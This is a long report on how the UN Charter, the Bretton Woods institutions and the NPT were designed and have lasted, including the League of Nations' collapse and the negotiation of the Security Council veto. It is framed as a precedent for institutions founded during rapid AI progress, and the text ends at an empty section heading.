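# The post-1945 international settlement as a precedent for durable AI-era institutions

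## What was settled after 1945, and what it means for an institution to last

The post-1945 international settlement is the set of institutions through which the victors of the Second World War wrote rules for peace and money and, a generation later, for nuclear weapons. It consists of the Charter of the United Nations (UN), which fifty nations signed in San Francisco on 26 June 1945; the International Monetary Fund (IMF) and the World Bank, which grew out of a conference at Bretton Woods, New Hampshire, in July 1944; and the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), which opened for signature on 1 July 1968. Each gives one or a few states a privileged position, which they still held in December 2026 even though the colonial empires had gone, the Soviet Union had dissolved and the structure of the world economy had changed. People who study artificial intelligence (AI) have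 recently become interested in this record because governments may found new institutions while AI is transforming the world.

The NPT came 23 years after the Charter, so calling it part of the postwar settlement stretches the term somewhat. The Charter does not mention nuclear weapons, which were first tested three weeks after it was signed. The treaty still belongs with the rest because it gave a special legal status to the same five countries that have permanent seats on the UN Security Council.

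### The Security Council and the General Assembly

The Security Council is the UN body with primary responsibility for peace and security. Five of its fifteen members are permanent: China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States, known as the "permanent five" or P5. The General Assembly elects the other ten for two-year terms, and no elected member can serve two terms in a row. Under the Charter, all UN member states agree to carry out the Council's decisions. The Council can impose sanctions, send peacekeepers and authorise the use of force.

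A Security Council decision needs nine votes. On anything except procedure, it also needs the agreement of the five permanent members, so any one of them can veto a resolution that the other fourteen members support. The great powers had settled the outline of this veto among themselves before the San Francisco conference opened. A permanent member that dislikes a resolution but does not want to stop it can abstain. The Council on Foreign Relations, in *What Does the UN Security Council Do?*, counted 162 resolutions blocked by Russia or the Soviet Union and 95 American vetoes as of August 2026. France and the United Kingdom have not cast a veto since 1989.

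All 193 UN members sit in the General Assembly and each has one vote, so Tuvalu's vote counts as much as China's. The Assembly can discuss almost anything, but on war and peace it can only make recommendations. While the Council is dealing with a dispute, the Assembly can't make recommendations on it unless the Council asks. The Assembly controls the UN's budget and decides how much each member pays. It also admits new members and appoints the Secretary-General, the UN's chief official, but it can do either only on the Council's recommendation, which is subject to the veto.

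### The IMF and the World Bank

The IMF promotes international monetary stability by monitoring the world economy and lending to countries in debt, currency or banking crises. The World Bank finances economic development in low- and middle-income countries. Neither gives its members equal votes. Each IMF member pays in a capital share, called its quota, which broadly reflects the size of its economy and largely determines its votes. The IMF reports that it has 191 members. Each has a governor, usually its finance minister or the head of its central bank, on the board that formally holds all the IMF's powers.

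The United States can block major decisions at the IMF because of its share of the votes, although no country has a veto by name. Such decisions need 85 per cent of the votes, and the United States held 16.52 per cent, according to *IMF and World Bank decision making and governance* (2020) by the Bretton Woods Project, a group that monitors the two institutions. All the other members together held 83.48 per cent. In principle, any member with more than 15 per cent would have the same power, and the United States would lose it by falling below that level. At the World Bank's main lending arm, the American share was 16.05 per cent on 1 April 2026, according to the World Bank's *United States* data sheet. Custom adds to American influence, since every president of the World Bank so far has been a US citizen.

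Voting shares ought to follow the world economy, but they adjust slowly. China produced 3.6 per cent of world output in 2000 and 17.7 per cent in 2024. Yet the Congressional Research Service's *China's Role in the International Financial Institutions* (2026) reports that China ranks only third by votes at both institutions, behind the United States and Japan, and has the widest gap of any member between its share of output and its share of votes.

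### The Non-Proliferation Treaty

The NPT, a treaty with no council or weighted votes, uses a date to sort states into two legal classes. The UN Office for Disarmament Affairs' *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)* defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that had made and exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. Five countries qualify. A country that tested its first bomb later cannot join them, however large its arsenal grows.

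The two classes have different obligations. The five promise not to give nuclear weapons to anyone or help other states get them. All the other parties promise not to acquire such weapons, and they accept inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that civilian nuclear material stays in civilian use. All parties, including the five, keep the right to peaceful nuclear energy and promise to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament, though the treaty sets no deadline for this.

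The five nuclear-weapon states are the five permanent members of the UN Security Council (the P5). The two groups did not quite match in 1968, because the government in Taiwan still held China's UN seat while the government in Beijing had the bomb.

### Three senses of durability

To say that these institutions have lasted can mean at least three different things, and an institution can last in one sense but not in another.

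One way for an institution to last is to keep existing, even if it has to replace its original purpose with another. The IMF is a good example because so little of its first job remains. It was founded to manage a system of fixed exchange rates, which broke down in the early 1970s. The Fund carried on with a broader mandate, which the Congressional Research Service's *The International Monetary Fund* describes as lending in many kinds of financial crisis and engagement on matters such as capital flows and financial regulation.

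Rigidity concerns an institution's rules. Article 23 of the UN Charter still names the Republic of China and the Union of Soviet Socialist Republics as permanent members of the Security Council. The first lost its place at the UN in 1971 and the second ceased to exist in 1991, and the People's Republic of China and Russia now hold their seats. Member states have amended the Charter, with changes taking effect in 1965, 1968 and 1973. These enlarged the Security Council from eleven members to fifteen, enlarged the Economic and Social Council twice, and adjusted some voting thresholds to match. None of them changed the permanent seats or the veto.

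Much of the explanation is the amendment threshold, the set of states that must agree before an institution's founding rules can change. Under the Charter, the IMF's Articles and the NPT, the states that hold a privilege can block its removal. Amending the Charter requires two thirds of the members, including all of the P5. The IMF's *Acceptances of the Proposed Amendment of the Articles of Agreement* gives the threshold for the Articles as three fifths of the members, with 85 per cent of the votes between them. Amending the NPT requires a majority of the parties, including all five nuclear-weapon states and every party then on the IAEA's board.

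The remaining sense is relevance, meaning that states still act on what the institution decides. The Council on Foreign Relations reports criticism of the Security Council for its paralysis over the wars in Gaza, Iran and Ukraine. Without a Security Council decision, other governments had nothing to carry out. This need not mean that the Charter broke down, because a body in which any one of five rivals can block a decision will often fail to decide. It can go on failing for decades while keeping all its members and its rules.

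The NPT shows that an institution can do well on one of the three parts and poorly on another. Its survival looks secure on paper. The parties decided in 1995 that it should continue in force indefinitely, and the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs counts 191 states that have joined, more than for any other arms limitation agreement. The 1967 cut-off date has not changed. But when the parties met in 2026 to review the treaty, the conference president proposed four versions of a final document without getting a consensus, according to the United Nations' *Eleventh NPT Review Conference*. That November, Euronews reported that Iranian members of parliament were discussing whether to leave the treaty (*Iran MPs debate possible shift in nuclear doctrine and exit from NPT*, 2026). Any party may leave on three months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events have put its supreme interests at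 risk. The count of 191 is therefore decent evidence of the treaty's survival but rather weak evidence of its relevance. Any verdict in this report on how well an institution has lasted needs all three parts.

### Why writers on AI look to 1945

Much of the recent interest comes from people who expect artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do essentially all the cognitive work people do. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, in *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), define it as AI that can perform every task at least as well and as cheaply as any given human. If AI systems took over one of those tasks, AI research, and used it to build better AI systems, progress might become very fast. Such a period is called an intelligence explosion. MacAskill and Moorhouse, in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), think that AI able to speed up research could fit a century of technological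 progress into a few years and bring hard-to-reverse decisions in quick succession.

The 1940s are an obvious place to look for the sort of rules that such a period tends to produce. A war had overturned the old order, and the UN Charter came into force less than sixteen months after the Bretton Woods conference opened. The winners wrote the rules and gave themselves the most powerful positions, which they largely still hold. In *Research note on the UN Charter*, Van der Merwe and Hadshar start from the common expectation that advanced AI will at some point lead to an international agreement on its use, and they choose the founding of the UN as one of the most salient modern examples of how such agreements come about. The note is rough, based on twenty hours' work, and they call its conclusions tentative. How closely an AI agreement would resemble the UN's founding is a separate question,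 not least because AI systems might one day enforce an institution's rules themselves.

### Lock-in

These writers use the term "lock-in" for an outcome they hope for in some cases and fear in others. In ordinary use, it suggests a trap. The philosopher Toby Ord used it in roughly this sense in *The Precipice* (2020), for a civilisation whose key features have become "almost impossible to change".

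Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman instead define lock-in by uncertainty. A feature of the world becomes locked in at a certain time if its long-run outcome was notably uncertain before then and is much less uncertain afterwards, because far fewer outcomes still have a non-trivial probability. They measure this uncertainty by the forecast of an extremely well-informed observer who had watched millions of civilisations like ours but still treated things like the weather as random. Human extinction is their plainest example.

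They give up the simpler definition because "impossible to change" leaves open who would be doing the changing. When some of the actors are beings whose makers designed them to dislike certain changes, it is hard to say whether those beings have the option of making them. Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), an essay by the philosopher William MacAskill, adds a more familiar difficulty. A ruling group might be able to reform its society whenever it liked, but never do so. By the ordinary test there is no lock-in, because someone could change the society, yet this is a central case of what people worry about when they use the word.

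MacAskill also points out that a locked-in feature need not stay the same. A society might be stuck in a cycle of boom and bust. One country might become dominant after the arrival of very advanced AI and then change its system of government several times, yet its having come out ahead of its rival would still shape everything later. Lock-in depends on how much the event narrowed the range of likely outcomes.

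The definition has two weaknesses. It does not distinguish a rash decision to fix today's opinions for ever from the settled view of a society that has reflected for a long time and would still listen to a new argument. It also has no sharp boundary, since nobody has said how much uncertainty is "notable". MacAskill accepts this vagueness and regards lock-in as a large amount of predictable path-dependence, meaning that early events steer later ones.

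The two definitions require different evidence about the postwar settlement. On the ordinary test, nothing is locked in, because the P5 and enough other members could abolish the veto by amendment in any year, and a state can leave the NPT. The uncertainty test depends on how 1945 changed the range of likely outcomes for a particular feature, such as which states have the last word on the use of force, and over what period. Eighty years of stability are not enough to establish that. An institution with a steady 1 per cent chance of collapse each year has a 45 per cent chance of lasting eighty years, but only about one chance in 23,000 of lasting a thousand. *AGI and Lock-in* is concerned with periods of millions of years.

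A long-lived arrangement that remains reversible may therefore not be locked in, even if its text has hardly changed since it was signed. Conversely, a treaty that does not last can lock in the feature it governs. This would happen if the NPT lapsed in a few decades but had by then permanently determined how many states would ever own nuclear weapons.

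## Why the League of Nations collapsed and the United Nations endured

The UN was the second attempt at a world organisation for peace. The first was the League of Nations, which the victors of the First World War set up through a treaty called the Covenant, in force from 10 January 1920. Like the UN, the League had an assembly of all its members, a smaller council on which great powers held permanent seats, and a secretariat. *The League Covenant and the UN Charter* (Dorn, 2008) compares the founding texts and shows that the Charter kept the Covenant's basic provisions and expanded them. But the League had lost most of its authority by 1936 and closed after 26 years, whereas the UN turned 81 in October 2026.

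### The League's machinery

Under Article 5 of the Covenant, the Council and the Assembly could decide most matters only if every member at the meeting agreed. They could decide procedural matters by majority vote.

Article 15 relaxed the unanimity rule for disputes by not counting the votes of the parties. Members promised to submit any dispute that might lead to a rupture to arbitration, a court or the Council, and to wait at least three months after the ruling or report before going to war. If the Council could not settle the dispute, it published a report. If all Council members except the parties agreed on the report, no League member could go to war with a party that complied with it. If they disagreed, each member could do whatever it thought right, which left a legal route to war. A party could also have the dispute moved to the Assembly, where a report needed the support of every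 Council member and a majority of the other members, again excluding the parties.

If a member broke these promises and went to war, Article 16 required the other members to treat this as an act of war against themselves and immediately cut off trade and finance. The Council could only recommend what military forces each government should contribute. The article did not specify who would decide whether a breach had occurred. In 1921 the Assembly adopted an amendment under which the Council would give an opinion on that question, but too few members ratified it. The Council could also expel an offender if all its other members agreed. Article 1 allowed any member to leave on two years' notice if it had met its international obligations.

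### Manchuria and Ethiopia

On 18 September 1931 Japanese troops in Manchuria, in north-eastern China, blew up a section of railway, blamed the Chinese and began to seize the region. China first appealed under Article 11, a general clause on threats of war that allowed the parties to a dispute to vote. In October the Council voted 13 to 1 for a Japanese withdrawal, but Japan's single vote defeated the resolution.

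China turned to Article 15 the following January. A committee of inquiry under the Earl of Lytton went to the region, but by the time it reported, Japan had set up a client state there, Manchukuo. On 24 February 1933 the Assembly adopted a resolution that drew on Lytton's proposals and found against Japan. Only Japan voted against it, and this time its vote did not count. The dispute procedure had worked, but it had taken seventeen months and led to very little. The Assembly formed a committee to coordinate a policy of not recognising Manchukuo. It did not find that Japan had resorted to war, a finding that would have triggered sanctions under Article 16. A month later Japan gave notice that it was leaving the League.

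The League acted much faster when Italy invaded Ethiopia on 3 October 1935. Within four days the members of the Council had found Italy in breach of the Covenant, and by mid-November most League members had stopped selling arms to Italy, lending it money and buying its goods. But they kept selling it oil, and Britain and France did not close the Suez Canal, through which Italy supplied its army. In December the British and French foreign ministers privately drew up a plan to give Italy much of Ethiopia. Their governments dropped the plan after it leaked to the press. Italian troops took the Ethiopian capital in May 1936, and League members lifted the sanctions on 15 July.

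### The departures and the end

Germany had joined in 1926 with a permanent seat on the Council. It gave notice in October 1933, nine months after Hitler came to power, complaining that the heavily armed states would not disarm or treat it as an equal. Italy gave notice in December 1937. The Covenant required states to meet their obligations before withdrawing, but this did not keep Japan in. *The Covenant of the League of Nations (Art. 1 to 26)*, an annotated edition from the US State Department's Office of the Historian, lists 63 states that belonged at one time or another. Seventeen of them withdrew, many of them Latin American countries with no part in these crises.

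The League expelled only one member, the Soviet Union, which attacked Finland on 30 November 1939. Finland appealed under Article 15, and the Soviet government declined to attend. On 14 December the Assembly condemned the attack, and the Council ruled the same day that the Soviet Union was no longer a member. Three Council members abstained and two were absent. The Council never met again. On 18 April 1946, with the UN already at work, the Assembly voted to dissolve the League from the following day, except for the work of winding up its affairs.

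### Four explanations for the collapse

The League's members could have done a good deal more under the rules they had, since nothing in the Covenant prevented an oil embargo. The Spectator (1946) wrote in the month the League closed that it "had the powers if its members would only apply them". Popular accounts often blame the League's design, particularly the unanimity rule. History Hit's *Why Did the League of Nations Fail?* argues that the League could accomplish little when any one nation could veto an otherwise united call for action. This fairly describes October 1931, but Japan's vote did not count in February 1933, and Italy could not block sanctions in 1935. A better criticism of the design is that it left every step that required sacrifice to individual governments.

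Others point to the absence of the United States. President Woodrow Wilson had been the League's main architect, but the Senate refused to approve the treaty. Providence's *Why the League of Nations Failed* (2018) relays thirteen reasons for failure from the writer George Stewart, with the American refusal foremost. Fisher (1938), in *A History of Europe*, called the refusal the gravest blow of all because economic sanctions could not work without American agreement. This argument is strong for Ethiopia, where American companies could have sold Italy any oil that League members withheld, although Britain and France did not need American help to close the Suez Canal. It is weaker for Manchuria. The US government also refused to recognise Manchukuo, but President Herbert Hoover opposed economic sanctions, and it's not obvious that a seat on the Council would have changed his mind.

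A third possible reason for the League's collapse is the Covenant's tie to the peace settlement. The Covenant formed Part I of the Treaty of Versailles, so Germany had to accept it in 1919 while the Allies kept Germany out of the League. Article 10 committed members to preserve one another's territory, which in Europe meant the borders that the victors had just drawn. Article 19 allowed the Assembly only to "advise" members to reconsider treaties that had become inapplicable. The League eventually tried to cut the link with Versailles through a protocol that would have removed references to the peace treaty from several articles, but it never came into force. By coincidence, the protocol opened for signature on 30 September 1938, the same day that Britain, France and Italy agreed at Munich to let Germany take part of Czechoslovakia.

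Resentment of the Treaty of Versailles explains Germany's departure from the League fairly well, but Japan's and Italy's less so. Both had been on the winning side and had permanent seats on the Council, although many Italians felt cheated by the peace.

Gladwyn Jebb, who led the British Foreign Office's planning for the UN from 1942, thought that no design could have saved the League. Van der Merwe and Hadshar quote his view that the League system was "about as perfect as the human mind could derive". He said it failed because the great powers could not agree on certain essential things, and that no international machine would work until they did. Alexander Cadogan, the Foreign Office's senior official, had handled League affairs for years and largely agreed. Ehrhardt (2022), in *Delivering on Ideas*, quotes him as writing in 1944 that "procedure is rather a secondary matter" and that everything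 depended on unity among the powers able to impose their will. On this account, different voting rules would not have changed the policies of Britain and France, which went easy on Italy because they wanted its help against Germany and were not going to fight Japan over Manchuria.

Jebb's explanation fits the two crises better than the other three do, but it is hard to disprove, because one can describe almost any failure of a security body as a failure of the great powers to agree. The larger problem is that it explains why the League failed to keep the peace but not why it disappeared. The great powers fell out again within a few years of 1945, over Germany, eastern Europe and Korea, yet the UN survived.

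The design does seem to matter for survival. The League's rules led it to judge great powers without giving it any way to enforce its judgments, and it then lost them as members. Japan gave notice a month after the Assembly found against it, Italy left after sanctions, and the League condemned and expelled the Soviet Union on the same day. (Germany, which left over disarmament, does not fit this pattern.) After the Soviet expulsion, Britain and France were the only great powers in the League. When the war ended, the two strongest countries in the world were the United States, which had never joined, and the Soviet Union, which the League had expelled, and neither had much reason to revive it.

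### The veto as a reason to stay

According to Burley and Davis (2020), Jebb, Cadogan and their colleague Charles Webster, a historian, concluded from the League's experience that great powers needed permanent seats and a veto. The jurist Richard Goldstone has written that there is "no question" that four of the five permanent members would have refused to join without a veto, but *The San Francisco Conference and the Evitable UN Vetoes* (2024) questions that certainty.

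Under the Charter, a permanent member that is party to a dispute is supposed to abstain when the Security Council votes on a peaceful settlement, but it can still veto sanctions or force, including against itself. It can also veto the Council recommendation required to expel a member. The League expelled the Soviet Union in December 1939, whereas the United Nations cannot expel a permanent member without that member's consent. A permanent member therefore has little to fear from belonging, and if it leaves, it loses its power to block decisions against its interests and its allies.

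In January 1950 the Soviet delegate, Yakov Malik, walked out of the Security Council because the Nationalist government in Taiwan still held China's seat. *Soviets boycott United Nations Security Council* reports that he vowed not to be bound by anything the Council decided while the Nationalists sat there, and that the other members carried on without him. When North Korea invaded South Korea on 25 June, no Soviet delegate was present to cast a veto. The Council condemned the attack and called on UN members to help repel it. McDougal and Gardner saw this as the first time a world organisation had launched a campaign of collective action against aggression, although the League's sanctions on Italy arguably came first. Malik returned in August to take his turn as the Council's president.

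Stalin (1950), in *Letter from Filipov [Stalin] to Soviet Ambassador in Prague*, defended the boycott to the Czechoslovak leader Klement Gottwald, who had asked about it. One of his four reasons for leaving was to give the United States "a free hand" to commit more foolishness. He said the Soviet Union had returned to keep exposing American policy and to stop the United States from using the Council's flag as cover for aggression. Historians disagree about how far to believe him. In the Wilson Center's *Did Stalin Lure the United States into the Korean War?*, Donggil Kim argues that Stalin stayed away on purpose because he wanted the Americans entangled in Korea. William Stueck reads the letter as an attempt to reassure a nervous ally after the event, and notes that Stalin had kept his delegate away in June against the advice of his top aides.

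If Stueck is right, the boycott was a mistake that showed the Soviet government how valuable its veto was. Kim's reading supports the theory less, since it means that Stalin gave up the veto deliberately when it suited him. On either reading, he wanted it back within two months of the vote on Korea, even though the Council had just backed a war against his ally. Japan had no comparable reason to return to Geneva, where its vote did not count in its own disputes. Stalin's letter to Gottwald gives no sign of loyalty to the UN. He wrote that the Soviet Union might leave the Council again and return again, depending on the international situation. He never withdrew from the UN itself, so the episode is only indirect evidence about what would make a state stay in the organisation.

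### Leaving and coming back

The Charter, unlike the Covenant, has no withdrawal clause. The usual explanation is that the founders wanted to discourage countries from leaving without forbidding it. According to *Termination of Membership in the United Nations* (1960), the San Francisco conference dropped a Uruguayan proposal to prohibit withdrawal. Some delegations feared that their countries would not ratify a permanent commitment. Another concern was that ordinary members might be bound by amendments they had opposed. The conference's official commentary said that omitting a clause was not meant to impair the right to withdraw. However, Schwelb (1967), in *Withdrawal from the United Nations the Indonesian Intermezzo*, cites a subcommittee at the same conference that reported a unanimous opinion that members should have no such right.

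Indonesia was in an undeclared conflict with its new neighbour Malaysia when Malaysia took a seat on the Security Council in 1965. In response, the Indonesian government wrote that it had decided to withdraw from the UN "at this stage and under present circumstances", and that it was also leaving agencies such as the Food and Agriculture Organization. Neither the Security Council nor the General Assembly took any formal action. On 1 March UN staff removed the Indonesian flag and name-plate, and the UN stopped listing Indonesia as a member and left it out of the scale of dues. President Sukarno planned a rival organisation, the Conference of New Emerging Forces, which would have given Indonesia an alternative to the UN, but it never met.

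The army had largely pushed Sukarno aside by September 1966, when Indonesia telegraphed that it would "resume full co-operation". According to a United Nations legal memorandum, Indonesia apparently regarded its absence as a pause in cooperation, and nothing the UN had done ruled this out. Six days after the memorandum, Indonesia took its seat again without an application or a vote on admission. It agreed to pay part of the dues it had missed. As Schwelb describes it, the underlying idea was that "the bond of membership" had continued throughout.

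The UN Charter's lack of a withdrawal clause did not stop Indonesia from leaving. It did make returning easier, because officials could decide afterwards that Indonesia had never withdrawn, which spared it a new application that could have been vetoed. But Indonesia returned mainly because its government changed. The Bretton Woods institutions are further evidence that exit rules matter less than one might expect. Their original articles let a member leave either institution at any time by written notice, without the two-year wait the League required, and both have lasted as long as the UN.

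### What else kept the UN going

The League did plenty of useful work outside security, which is a popular explanation for the UN's survival. It supervised the administration of former German and Ottoman territories, sponsored a world court and registered 4,834 treaties. The Spectator also credited it with stopping several quarrels between smaller states. None of this saved the League once the great powers had left, though the UN took over much of the work and founded a successor to the court. Such services give members a reason to value an organisation, but probably not a decisive one in a serious quarrel. Indonesia, for example, was willing to give up the Food and Agriculture Organization.

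Nuclear deterrence, the fear that an attack would bring nuclear retaliation, may be more important. The League ended in a general war between great powers, and the UN has never faced one. If deterrence prevented such a war after 1949, when the Soviet Union tested its first bomb, the Charter's rules would deserve little of the credit for the UN's survival. The Cold War standoff may also have helped by making each side reluctant to leave a worldwide platform to the other. Jebb himself came round to something like this view. In *Character Sketches*, Brian Urquhart, Jebb's assistant in 1945, quotes him as saying years later that the superpowers might sometimes ignore the machinery altogether, but "the great thing is that it should be there" when they came to the edge of the abyss.

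Two cases are too few to distinguish between these explanations. The UN differed from the League in having the veto, American membership, a founding treaty separate from the peace terms, nuclear-armed members and a two-sided Cold War, all more or less from the start. Any one of these, or several together, could have made the difference. The cases are also not independent, because the people who designed the UN had watched the League fail and chose many of the UN's rules in response.

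The UN may also have survived because it did less in the kind of dispute that broke the League. When Italy invaded Ethiopia, the League imposed sanctions under its Covenant, but they were inadequate and lasted only eight months. Italy left the League soon afterwards. In the autumn of 1956 Britain and France attacked Egypt and vetoed the Security Council's resolutions on the attack. Days later the Soviet Union sent tanks into Budapest and vetoed the resolution on Hungary. The General Assembly called on all three to withdraw their forces, but it could only make recommendations. None of them faced UN sanctions or left the organisation, and Soviet troops stayed in Hungary until 1991.

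## Writing the UN Charter, 1941–1945

The permanent seats and the veto came out of about four years of planning, nearly all of it by officials of two or three governments. In August 1941, four months before the United States entered the war, President Franklin Roosevelt and Prime Minister Winston Churchill issued the Atlantic Charter, a statement of aims that anticipated a "wider and permanent system of general security" but did not mention an international organisation. When fifty governments met in San Francisco in April 1945 to write the UN Charter, the great powers had already chosen the permanent members, agreed on a voting formula and given themselves control over amendments. The other states spent two months trying to loosen these terms. On amendments, they won only a promise that they could raise the matter again later.

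### The American draft

The US State Department began planning a postwar organisation in 1939 under Leo Pasvolsky. The work lapsed, then resumed in early 1942 in a subcommittee that met 45 times in nine months and sent Roosevelt a first draft in March 1943, according to van der Merwe and Hadshar, who rely heavily on Stephen Schlesinger's history *Act of Creation* (2003). Sumner Welles, the Under Secretary of State, preferred regional blocs, while the Secretary, Cordell Hull, wanted one central body. After a scandal forced Welles to resign in August 1943, the later drafts followed Hull's preference.

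Roosevelt wanted "Four Policemen", the United States, Britain, the Soviet Union and China, to keep order. Garcia writes in *De como o Brasil quase se tornou membro permanente*, a study of how Brazil nearly gained a permanent seat, that Roosevelt also called this the "trusteeship of the powerful" (translated from the Portuguese). In October 1943 the four governments declared in Moscow that they would found an organisation based on the "sovereign equality" of all peace-loving states.

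Two months later Hull sent Roosevelt a plan that gave four of these equal states a special position. The US State Department's *Memorandum by the Secretary of State to President Roosevelt* proposed an Executive Council on which the four would have "indeterminate tenure", alongside members elected for a year at a time. The General Assembly could change the list of privileged members by a two-thirds vote, but only if every privileged member voted in favour. The rule that makes the permanent seats so hard to remove was in the American plan sixteen months before the San Francisco conference opened.

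Hull's planners were less sure about the veto, and offered two options for decisions on settlements, threats and force. The first required unanimity among the four powers. The second required a three-fourths vote, so three powers could overrule the fourth, and in its strictest version the outvoted power would have had to carry out the decision. Under both options, a state's vote would not count in its own dispute. Van der Merwe and Hadshar describe this draft as already containing a Big Four veto, but only the unanimity option did. Roosevelt initialled the memorandum "OK FDR" on 3 February 1944.

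### Dumbarton Oaks and Yalta

The great powers negotiated the plan at Dumbarton Oaks, an estate in Washington, from August to October 1944. The Soviet Union was not yet at war with Japan, and Stalin did not want his delegation to meet with Japan's enemy China. The Americans and British therefore met the Soviet delegation for more than five weeks and then the Chinese for nine days.

On the twelfth day of the talks, the three delegations went over an agreed text for a council of eleven, with permanent seats for the four powers and, "in due course", France. Edward Stettinius, who led the American group, records in *Progress Report on Dumbarton Oaks Conversations* that he withdrew a request to make Brazil a sixth permanent member because the British and Soviet groups opposed it. He then suggested a general clause allowing for more permanent seats in future. Alexander Cadogan, for Britain, hoped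 that no such clause would be necessary, and Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet ambassador, thought it unsuitable at that stage. Cadogan added that anyone who later wanted a sixth permanent member could use the amendment process, which would require the consent of every existing permanent member.

The conference did not settle how the Council would vote, although van der Merwe and Hadshar list voting procedures among the things it agreed on. All four powers wanted a veto, but they disagreed about whether a great power could use it in a dispute to which it was a party. The Americans, British and Chinese thought a party should abstain. Gromyko refused to accept this, and the published proposals carried a note that voting was "still under consideration".

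Stalin repeated the refusal in a letter to Roosevelt that December. Roosevelt had doubts too, and in January 1945 he told officials he worried that a quarrel between the United States and Mexico could come before the Council without an American vote. The eventual compromise, now in the Charter, requires a permanent member to abstain from votes on the peaceful settlement of its own dispute but lets it vote on sanctions or force. The British had accepted this by mid-January, according to US State Department records. Vyacheslav Molotov, the Soviet foreign minister, accepted it on 7 February, during Roosevelt, Churchill and Stalin's meeting at Yalta, in Crimea.

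The journalist James Reston wrote in 1946 that the Soviet government and the American Senate had both opposed weakening the veto, and that "no group of nations can withstand such a coalition". Robert James, a lawyer, quotes Reston in *The San Francisco Conference and the Evitable UN Vetoes*. He argues that a common account of these months, in which Stalin forced the veto on reluctant allies, confuses a quarrel about abstention with one about the veto itself. The Senate mattered because it had kept the United States out of the League, and Roosevelt and his successor, Harry Truman, put senators from both parties on the delegation to San Francisco.

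### How the veto protects itself

The privilege rests on Articles 23, 27 and 108 of the Charter. Article 23 names the five permanent members and sets no test, term or review date for them. It requires the Assembly to consider a candidate's contribution to peace and the geographical spread of seats when electing the other members. Article 27 requires the permanent members' "concurring votes" for any decision that is not procedural. Under Article 108, an amendment takes effect once two thirds of the Assembly have adopted it and two thirds of the UN's members have ratified it, "including all the permanent members of the Security Council".

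Abolishing the veto would require amending Article 27, which takes ratification by 129 of the 193 members, including all five permanent members. The other 188 could supply 129 ratifications by themselves, but a single permanent member's refusal would still stop the change. Amending Article 108 first to remove this requirement would need the same five ratifications, as would striking a country's name from Article 23. Each permanent member can therefore protect the other four's privileges as well as its own. For example, China could block an amendment giving France's seat to another country even if every other member, including France, supported it.

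Refusing is also easy, because a permanent member can simply not ratify an amendment, and the Charter sets no deadline. Amendments do not go through the Security Council, so the member does not have to cast a public veto. Each country ratifies under its own constitution, which for a treaty in the United States normally requires two thirds of the Senate. In a full Senate, 34 senators could be enough to block an amendment.

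The American delegation understood the value of its veto over amendments. The US State Department's *Minutes of the Sixty-Sixth Meeting of the United States Delegation* (1945) record a discussion of whether a state should be free to withdraw if the members passed an amendment it could not accept. Senator Arthur Vandenberg, the leading Republican, objected that such a clause would help other countries but not the United States, which could veto any amendment it did not accept.

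### The smaller states at San Francisco

Herbert Evatt, Australia's minister for external affairs, was the most persistent critic of the veto. Dee's *Dr H.V. Evatt and the Negotiation of the United Nations Charter* quotes the *New York Times* calling him the "most brilliant and effective voice of the Small Powers". Evatt objected to a veto on talking but did not try to abolish the veto altogether. He told reporters that he did not mind a veto "in a shooting-match", since the big powers would have to do the shooting.

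*Forde and Evatt to Chifley* (1945), a cable to Australia's acting prime minister, sets out the case Evatt had made in committee against the Yalta voting formula. Under the formula, a great power with no part in a dispute could stop the Council from helping to settle it, even if the other ten Council members and both parties wanted help. Evatt could find no satisfactory argument for this. He also pointed out that the great powers' ability to block Charter amendments gave them "a right of veto in perpetuity". Fourteen delegations, including Canada, Brazil, Mexico, Belgium and Egypt, supported him on peaceful settlement. The four sponsoring powers had five supporters, two of which were Soviet republics with their own seats. South Africa said it would vote for the formula only to keep the great powers united, and France took much the same position.

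Evatt and his allies sent the sponsors 23 questions asking exactly what the veto covered. While preparing their answer, the sponsors discovered that they disagreed. On 1 June the Soviet delegation announced that a permanent member could veto even the discussion of a dispute, as Forde and Evatt reported home three days later. The Americans rejected this. Truman's envoy Harry Hopkins was in Moscow for talks about Poland, and on 6 June he raised the question with Stalin, who called it "an insignificant matter" and gave way. Stettinius, by now Secretary of State, later wrote that if Stalin had backed Molotov on this point, the San Francisco conference would not have produced a United Nations.

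The sponsors then issued a joint statement, which the United Nations reprints in its official record of practice under Article 27. They accepted that no single member could prevent discussion. But they argued that even an investigation might begin a "chain of events" that ended with the Council having to use force, and that the states that would supply most of the force had to be able to stop the chain early. This was a serious answer to Evatt, but the same argument would justify a veto over discussion, since a debate can also begin a chain of events. That was more or less the Soviet position, which the other sponsors had just rejected.

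The statement also denied that the veto was a new right, since the permanent members of the League's Council had always had one. The US State Department's *Minutes of the Fifty-Fifth Meeting (Executive Session) of the United States Delegation* (1945) trace this line to a Chinese request. The claim was accurate, but it omitted that every other member of the League's Council had the same right. Asked who would decide whether a question was procedural, the sponsors replied that this decision would itself be subject to the veto. A permanent member could thus use one veto to have a matter classed as substantive and a second to defeat it.

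On 8 June Senator Tom Connally told the American delegation that he meant to inform the small powers that the United States considered the Charter's wording essential to its joining. When he addressed the committee, he said its members could go home and report that they had defeated the veto, but they would also have to say, "We tore up the charter!" He then ripped up his copy of the draft and threw the pieces on the table.

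Evatt's amendment to exempt peaceful settlement from the veto lost by 20 votes to 10, with 15 abstentions and 5 delegations absent. In *Evatt to Chifley* (Evatt, 1945), a cable sent minutes after the vote, he called the result "remarkable evidence of general approval" for his view. That was a generous reading of a two-to-one defeat, but he had some grounds for it, since only 20 of the 50 delegations had voted with the great powers, and the abstainers included Belgium, Canada and India, which had declared support for his general position. The committee approved the veto by 30 votes to 2, with Colombia and Cuba opposed and 15 delegations abstaining.

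The threat behind these votes was believable because, under Article 110, the Charter could not come into force until all five permanent members had ratified it. It is harder to say how much of the veto the threat covered. Truman wrote in his memoirs that no arrangement without a veto would have passed the Senate, and there is little reason to doubt him. It is less certain that the Senate would have rejected a Charter that let the Council propose mediation over one great power's objection, because the State Department itself had been willing to consider a much weaker veto eighteen months earlier.

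The sponsors' main argument for the veto, that they would have to provide armed forces, also became much weaker within a few years. Article 43 called on members to agree to put forces at the Council's disposal, but they never concluded those agreements, and the committee of military chiefs that was to direct the forces was effectively defunct by 1948. The veto remained because it did not legally depend on the forces.

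### The promise of a review

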